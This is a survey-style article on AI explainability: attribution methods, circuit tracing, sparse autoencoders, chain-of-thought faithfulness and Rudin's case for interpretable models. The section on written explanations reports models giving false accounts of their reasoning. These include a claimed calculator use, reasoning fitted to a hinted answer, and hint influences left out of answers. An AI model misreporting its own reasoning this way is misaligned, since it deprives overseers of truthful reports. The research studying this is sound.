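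Their account lets users reconcile many disagreements between methods, provided they know which neighbourhood each method covers and which one their question concerns. The responses in Krishna and colleagues' study suggest that many users don't know this. Some disagreements may also arise because a method fits the model badly even in its own neighbourhood.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to adjust how much the methods disagree when they train a model, so methods may agree partly because a developer trained the model to make them agree. More generally, Günther and colleagues note that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless.

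Even correctly calculated attribution scores may reflect chance differences in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed changed the top SHAP feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its example, a lender retrains a model 20 times. SHAP ranks income as the main factor in about half of the resulting models and the debt-to-income ratio in the rest, and its values are correct for each model. An applicant told that income was the main reason for her refusal may therefore have an accurate explanation of the lender's model, even though the main reason would have been different with another model trained on the same records.

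## Explanations from a model's internals and from its own words

SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish the bank model that calculates an income shortfall from the one that has memorised postcode figures. Researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to find out which calculation took place. With a language model, they can also ask it how it reached its output. Both methods can mislead, because researchers can misread an activation and a model can write a false account of its own arithmetic.

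### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe can read a property accurately from a network's activations even if the network makes no use of it. Suppose a bank's network turns each file into three internal numbers, which its last layer combines:

score = 5 × first + 3 × second + 0 × third

If the third number rises steadily with the applicant's age, a probe can predict her age from it almost perfectly, even though the last layer doesn't use that number.

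Researchers intervene to check whether a network uses the information. Changing the third number doesn't change the score, while raising the first by 2 adds ten points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching, the usual technique for real networks. Researchers run the model on a prompt and then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. They then repeat one run with a component's activation copied from the other. Copying from the altered run into the original tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is enough to restore the answer.

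The result can depend on the replacement value, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference. These activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 that typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. The tests showed that the model needed this constant signal, but they didn't show that the neurons held knowledge about capitals, even though the zeroing result alone seemed to suggest it.

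### Sparse autoencoders

Since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, many researchers look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d belongs to one unit, and z is how active that unit is. Training reduces the error in the sum while penalising activity, so most z values are zero for any given text. For example, a pair of activations (2, 2) could be written as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), which needs two units, or as 2 × (1, 1), which needs one and is favoured by the penalty. But the usual training objective doesn't measure how the network uses the activations afterwards, so the network might still use the two activations separately.

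Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's units by reading the texts that activate each one most, and a unit that responds only to legal terms, for example, looks like a discovery about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested the method on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. Reconstructions by four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right units.

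The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that they had prevented from learning freely. Some kept their directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values, and a "soft-frozen" version could adjust its random directions only a little. These are the paper's headline results, mainly for activations from Gemma-2-2B:

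| What the test measures | Constrained version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well a written label predicts which texts activate a unit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single units identify a concept, such as a text's language | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Whether changing units alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two tests. The closest matches generally came from the soft-frozen version, which could still learn a lot despite its random start. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

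Completely fixed directions mostly did worse than fully trained ones, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on the fact-editing test compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Training the directions evidently helps, but random ones score well enough that a respectable result on these tests is only weak evidence that the units are variables the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

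### Attribution scores for internal units

SHAP can also score the units if they are treated as a model's input features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a linear probe to tell from the units whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Then they increased each of 116 units inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

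| Score given to each unit | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The probe's own weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave a weak indication of which units mattered and none of which way they pushed the output. The probe's weights did the reverse.

SHAP's failure on direction is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. With a linear probe, a unit's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in the baseline reviews. Both sets were random samples of the same collection, so that difference should be close to zero, and its sign is largely due to chance. SHAP scores for individual reviews avoid this problem, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was still only 0.144 among active units.

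The experiment also has a mismatch, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2. The probe may rely on information that GPT-2 holds but does not use. If so, even a perfect explanation of the probe would be wrong about GPT-2. The experiment is therefore a good warning about explaining a language model through a probe, but a weaker test of SHAP itself. In a version with a non-linear probe, the results of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated moderately to strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80), but poorly with the measured effects.

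Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the units whose activity had changed, scoring 0.792 where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word that carried the opinion, it scored 0.520. They suggest that a deletion shifts many units, each too slightly to find.

### Tracing a circuit

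Researchers look for circuits, sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour, because even a correct label for a unit does not explain how the model gets from one step to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024.

They first trained a substitute made of 30 million sparse units, which are easier to read than the model's layers of neurons. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added correction terms for the substitute's errors. They then calculated how strongly each active unit influenced later units and the next word, discarded the weak links and grouped related units by hand. The diagram this produced describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed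 or added the same groups of units in Claude.

For example, Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed "Dallas" units activating "Texas" units, which combined with "capital" units to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised association operated alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" units and activated "California" units taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". The hypothesis predicted that specific answer, so this is much better evidence than a change to an unpredicted wrong answer.

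Another intervention showed that Claude sometimes chose a rhyme in advance, although Anthropic's researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and "rabbit" units were already active at the line break. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that suppressing those units produced a line ending in "habit", and adding a "green" concept produced a sensible line ending in "green". The planning units had an effect only when the researchers changed them at the line break.

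These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half of the poems. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers suppressed units by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which may push the network outside its normal range. Their technique also guarantees some of the agreement between the predicted and observed changes inside the model, so they put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

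### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when run alone.

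Each circuit also had many interpretations. A circuit can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which are different algorithms. The researchers assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way consistent with their activations and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations across all the circuits.

Running a circuit by itself tests only its behaviour, so Méloux and colleagues also used interventions. They started with two algorithms and, for each, looked for neurons in the XOR network that responded to interventions as the algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different ways.

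*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) identifies a more general problem with this kind of matching between an algorithm and a network. The matching requires a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, and if that translation can be arbitrarily complex, it can perform the computation that researchers credit to the network. The paper concludes that the matching is vacuous unless the translation is limited in advance.

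A better experiment can sometimes narrow several possible explanations to one. If a network has two parallel pathways that can each produce the answer, a circuit containing either one will pass as an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also intervening on single components leaves only one explanation in this case.

Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not always matter. Someone who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions, and the swap from Texas to California is useful even if another description would have predicted the same result. But uniqueness matters to someone who claims that an explanation shows how the model reached its answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes moving from "a circuit that produces the behaviour" to "the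 circuit" as a common way of claiming more than the evidence supports.

Toy networks may also exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations as they trained networks on more tasks at once, up to four. But *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem in larger models, where paraphrasing the prompts that define a behaviour can yield a substantially different circuit.

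Yavuz tested how much of a circuit is needed, following up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz used three smaller models and similar two-step questions. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step switched the model's preference to that step's answer ("Simba" in the *Lion King* question) in 28 of 32 cases. Copying in the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to switch the preference in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough.

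Activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the original answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. The intervention reliably produced "Simba", but calling these "the Simba neurons" would be wrong.

Circuits that look different may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests detected separate mechanisms. The details of any one circuit may still reflect the search that found it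 more than the model.

### What the model wrote about a sum

Tracing a circuit takes hours of expert work even for a short prompt, but asking the model to explain its answer takes seconds. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two methods on the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly.

Inside the model, they found two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other looked up only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

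The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used this procedure. They also traced the sum in this conversation and found the same two paths.

An intervention supports the researchers' account of the last digit. The same lookup units were active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year had to be 1995. Replacing the units for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9" changed the year to 1998, as expected from a lookup. The tracing is incomplete, so it cannot rule out undetected carrying, but the written explanation still omits the rough estimate.

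Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating people's explanations of how they add, which were in its training data. Because the model's explanation describes how people add, it sounds plausible but doesn't match what the model does. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and found that they represented numbers as points on a kind of spiral and apparently added them by manipulating it. Models may well differ in how they add, but this isn't the schoolbook method either.

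Claude wrote its account of the sum after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use its earlier steps when producing later ones, and the text may be part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that the written steps reflected the computation in some cases but not in others. For the square root of 0.64, the circuit showed Claude working out the square root of 64, as its text implied. For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation.

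The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem with a hint that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the circuit showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. Its written answer presented 0.8 as the result of calculating the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, a misleading suggestion never changed the final answer. The researchers already suspected what they would find, so the experiment shows that tracing can confirm false reasoning, but not that it can discover it.

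### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can change a hint in a prompt and see whether the answer changes without access to the model's internals, so they can run such tests on a large scale. Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023 by adding cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. They found that the cues swayed models whose chains of thought never mentioned them.

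Later studies measured this as a rate. They asked models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option, selected the cases where the hint swayed the answer, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Chen and other researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same kinds on 12 models with public weights, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs.

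| Study | Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. A model's training method and family predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

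We can't safely conclude that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because the studies cover mostly different models and the rates depend on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance on hints that appealed to someone's opinion.

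Many models now produce a long private chain of thought followed by a short answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions it | 32.4% | 55.4% |
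| Chain of thought does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, a user who saw only the answer would have missed an influence mentioned in the chain of thought. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example, with a relevant word in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

Keyword counts are crude because they can include irrelevant matches and miss paraphrases. The list for one kind of hint included "source" and the list for another included "pattern", and both words can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made without a hint. And a chain of thought can mention a hint without acknowledging that it decided the answer, so the share of chains that contained a relevant word, 87.8%, is not a rate of faithfulness.

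If a hint changed the model's answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning left out a cause. A mention of the hint proves less, because the rest of the reasoning could still be invented. Like the tests with planted cues, these experiments check for one known influence and cannot show whether the explanation is otherwise complete.

### When the answer depends on the writing

Hint experiments may underestimate how much a chain of thought can reveal. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have argued that it can be informative even when it is not strictly faithful. Young sees the difference between the chains of thought and the answers as evidence for this view.

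The argument is most convincing for tasks that a model cannot do without writing. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word, one pass through its layers. That is enough to add 36 and 59 or to pick up a hinted answer, so the text in those cases need not play any part in producing the answer. But when a calculation has too many steps for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it reliably gets such problems right, without a hint or a lucky guess, the text probably contains some of the steps that produced the answer.

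Researchers can also test a chain of thought by intervening on its text. Suppose a model is adding a long column of figures and has written a running total of 412. A researcher changes it to 512 and lets the model continue. If the final answer rises by 100, the written total was part of the computation. If the answer stays the same, the model was getting it some other way. Lanham and colleagues ran such experiments on earlier Claude models, cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. According to Young, they found that how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task, so no single rate of faithfulness would describe a model.

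Even a running total that passes this test does not show how the model did each addition, which could involve the same parallel paths as 36 + 59. It also does not rule out other influences on the output. For example, a model might correctly work out in writing that an applicant can afford a loan, then reject her application because of her postcode, which it does not mention.

For some tasks, Lyu and colleagues ensured that the answer depended on the written reasoning by having a language model translate each question into a program, which separate software then ran. The program accurately shows how the software produced the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Young notes that the method also doesn't extend to open-ended questions, which are hard to turn into code.

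## The argument for using interpretable models instead

Researchers who explain a finished model have to accept whatever model they are given. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should choose a different model in the first place. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

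1. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the model would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs.
2. In high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, people cannot accept explanations that may be wrong about the case in front of them.
3. Developers who make the effort can usually find an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
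4. They should therefore use the interpretable model.

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the simpler model agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which ones.

### COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. As part of its evidence, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race still predicted the scores after accounting for age and criminal history.

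Rudin, drawing on criticism by criminologists, objects that a model that imitates another need not use the same features. Suppose the COMPAS score falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and then levels off. A linear model cannot follow that curve, so it will misjudge young people's scores. If one racial group is younger on average, the linear model can correct some of these errors by using race, even if COMPAS does not. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through age and criminal history.

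This objection does not affect ProPublica's other main finding. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. That finding comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it holds whatever formula produced the scores.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida:

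- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives in that county. A defendant can check the list by hand and object to it, for instance because it treats young men more harshly than young women.

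Rudin adds that COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, which makes typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of files will contain at least one error. The company behind COMPAS disputes the count, saying that most of the questionnaire assesses people's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, about 6% of files would have an error in those inputs.

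COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, is an odd example of a model that nobody can understand. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The example is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. It shows that a short list of rules can match COMPAS in one county, but not that such a list can match the best machine learning. Rudin relies on other studies for that broader claim. They found little difference in accuracy between standard and interpretable methods of predicting reoffending.

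### Whether an inexact explanation can be good enough

An imperfect imitation of a model must be wrong somewhere, but many explanations make a narrower claim. A bank can correctly tell an applicant that she would have got her loan with an income of £45,000 without reproducing its formula. Rudin replies that such counterfactual explanations are often not enough. One applicant might find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and the bank doesn't know which change to suggest. This is a good objection to relying on counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that they are false.

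Some philosophers also defend imitations. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) compares them to idealisations, the deliberate simplifications that scientists use. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false of every real gas, yet the law helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature. Fleisher argues that, similarly, when an explanation model works well, it is an idealised representation of the black box and helps people understand why it made a decision. On this view, an explanation can give adequate understanding without matching the model perfectly or computing its output in a similar way.

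Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has not historically demanded strict truth, but asks which distortions are acceptable. *SIDEs* describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed deposits from roads spread only five kilometres and deposits from farms much further. The simplification saved computing time, but it put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

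An explanation of a loan refusal can go wrong in the same way. Leaving out the postcode is harmless if it hardly affected the decision, but misleading if it was the reason for the refusal. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails because they can measure real gases. People who receive a post-hoc explanation seldom have such a check, since tests of faithfulness are indirect and an impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from SHAP or Integrated Gradients. Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too strong, but Fleisher's defence doesn't resolve her worry that users can't tell good explanations from bad ones.

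### Whether the decision needs an explanation

A wrong explanation might also matter less than Rudin thinks if the model's decisions are good. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it worked. A hospital could rely on a black box in the same way if careful trials showed it was accurate.

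In *Machine learning in medicine*, Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) reply that the methods for appraising drugs do not fully cover models that make decisions in place of clinicians. They argue that treating a model's recommendation like a human instruction undermines some of the precedents courts use to judge negligence, and that explainable algorithms may make bias easier to find and reduce. Models can also be harder to validate than drugs, because a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas the pneumonia networks that learned to recognise hospitals did worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

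A more basic limit of London's comparison is that it doesn't cover the cases Rudin is concerned with, where an interpretable model works as well as a black box. Psychiatrists who prescribed lithium did not turn down an equally effective drug that they understood, so the comparison supports using a black box when it works better than the alternatives.

Zerilli and colleagues, also in 2019, objected that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* calls many human explanations post-hoc fabrications. But a court may be able to get a readable model, an option it doesn't have with judges. A single model may also decide thousands of cases, so a hidden fault in it can do more damage than one judge's bad habit. As with London's objection,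 much depends on whether the readable model is as accurate as an opaque one.

### Many good models for the same data

Rudin's reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type for which:

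error of the model ≤ error of the best model + θ

The errors are those on the training data, and the researcher chooses the margin θ. If the best model gets 27% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model that gets 28% or fewer wrong.

A large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. Suppose every complicated model has a simple neighbour that gives nearly the same outputs, as a short decision tree may for a deep one. If the good complicated models are spread widely enough, some simple models must lie among them. Mathematically, the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping regions that fit inside it, where each region is twice as wide as the largest allowed gap between a complicated model and its simple neighbour.

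Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that noise leads to a large set of models that perform about equally well. For example, whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on events that no application could record, such as a later illness. Complicated models tend to learn chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new cases. Developers who notice this switch to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

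By the same argument, replacing a black box may be easier than explaining it. A short decision tree needs to capture only the predictable part of people's behaviour to predict defaults as well as a network does, but to imitate the network it has to copy every variation in the network's output, including those that don't improve accuracy. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when someone approximates a finished model, even where there is none in predicting the real outcomes.

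### Accuracy on loan data

Rudin and colleagues tested the idea on credit histories from the American scoring company FICO, with 23 features for each person. The task was to predict who would default, and these are some of the results:

| Model | Correct predictions | Variation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | ±1.7 points |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | ±2.2 points |
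| Boosted trees | 72.3% | ±2.4 points |
| Generalised additive model | 72.4% | ±1.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | ±2.3 points |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | ±2.0 points |

Random forests and boosted trees are hard to read because they combine many decision trees. The interpretable two-layer model computes a small score for each category of features and then combines them. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72%, and a program found it in 8.1 seconds.

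Rudin's group ran this comparison and built the model that came top. The results also vary by about two percentage points between tests, so a real difference of one point could go unnoticed. For a lender with a million applicants, that difference would mean 10,000 more wrong predictions. However, the group did not choose a dataset known to suit simple models. FICO supplied the data for a competition in explaining black boxes, and the organisers had assumed that accurate interpretable models did not exist.

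Older evidence comes from outside the group. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at the same company, then called Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well, and that an interpretable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman, who believed that accuracy generally required complexity, dismissed this as an exception.

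Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data.

Equally accurate models can rely on different features, which is a less welcome consequence of having many good models. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time in the FICO data and recorded how much each model's error measure rose. Scrambling the share of available credit that people were using raised the error measure by 23% for logistic regression but not at all for the two-layer model. As with the retrained loan models, the true reason for a refusal can depend on which model the lender chooses. Rudin regards this choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes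 most sense to them, but a lender can also pick the model whose reasons look best.

### The cost of finding one

Finding the best simple model is a hard computational problem. CORELS, for example, looks for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds only rules that reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Broward County data in under a minute.

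Lack of expertise and lack of profit may be bigger obstacles to using interpretable models. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models, and that a company can hardly charge for each prediction from a rule list that anyone can copy. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker version of this rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

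In a later paper, Rudin and colleagues treat interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions but allow exceptions. These include models that are always right, tasks where nobody needs a reason for the output, and cases where building an interpretable model is impractical.

### Images and text

The argument from noise is much weaker for images and text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is no randomness in the right answer to limit how accurate complicated models can be. Rudin accepts in her 2025 essay that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing.

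In 2019 Rudin was more hopeful about images, reporting that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though she gave no figures. But the experiments in which such a network relied on image compression show that a user can see which patches matched and still misunderstand why. Similar accuracy is not enough to support Rudin's argument if the explanation is misleading.

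For language, the strongest recent test is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which the company described in August 2026 and which has about 8 billion parameters. A language model normally turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, then uses that list to calculate a score for each word it might write. Steerling first splits the list into three parts that add up to the original. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each word's score splits in the same way:

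score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

Suppose the word "olive" gets a score of 10. Five points might come from labelled concepts such as "Mediterranean cuisine", four from concepts the model learned without labels, and one from the residual, which is whatever the concepts don't capture. The split is exact, so nobody has to estimate the contributions afterwards.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs got the labels by having a language model tag millions of documents, grouping the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and training another model to label the full training text. Steerling also has about three times as many unlabelled concepts. The final version uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at each position in the text.

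The concept module makes up only 4% of Steerling's parameters. To test whether it would limit the performance of larger models, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, varying the computing power used by a factor of about a thousand. The prediction error added by the module did not grow with scale. From these smaller runs, the researchers predicted that Steerling would have an error of 2.61 on their measure, but its actual error was 2.72.

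Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Steerling fell further behind after additional training to follow instructions, averaging 33.6% on six tests while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

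Guide Labs tested its own system. The scores do not isolate any performance lost to interpretability, because the other models had different training data and more computing power, and there was no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module to compare with. Steerling also had problems unrelated to its concepts, such as too little mathematics and code in its original training text, which later training only partly corrected.

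The exact split leaves much unexplained. Before instruction training, about 88% of the total size of the contributions came from concepts and 12% from the residual. But the 88% includes the unlabelled concepts, so it does not measure how much a person could understand from the labels. At least in this design, attributing every contribution to a concept also reduced performance. When Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model by removing the residual, its abilities suffered enough that they put the residual back.

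The labels are imperfect too. An automated judge rated how well each label matched the words that its concept made more likely, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. The labelled and unlabelled concepts also overlapped more after instruction training, which may indicate concept leakage. The split covers only the last step of the computation, so it does not show how the network's earlier layers computed that "Mediterranean cuisine" was relevant.

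Steerling is also far less capable than the strongest current models. Before instruction training, it solved 8% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, while leading models could solve nearly all of them by 2025. Those models also use far more computing power than any in Guide Labs' experiments, so it is uncertain whether the module's drawback would stay small at their scale. Rudin does not yet have an interpretable model of similar accuracy to recommend for work that needs their abilities.

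## What responsible-AI guidance and law require of explanations

Rudin proposed banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. The main American and European rules on credit decisions instead allow lenders to use complex models but give the people affected a right to reasons.

Rules about explaining AI decisions can require different things. One rule might require only that a bank give an applicant some explanation, another that the applicant can understand it, and another that it accurately describe the model.

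### NIST's four principles

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. They accept that some AI systems may not need explanations.

The first principle, explanation, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so a system that gave random reasons would meet it. The second, meaningful, requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. The third, explanation accuracy, adds a requirement missing from the first two, that the explanation be true. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right.

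Accuracy and ease of understanding can conflict, because a full account of a model may be useless to most people. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the level of detail vary with the audience, as a neuroscientist might describe a finding differently to a colleague and a parent.

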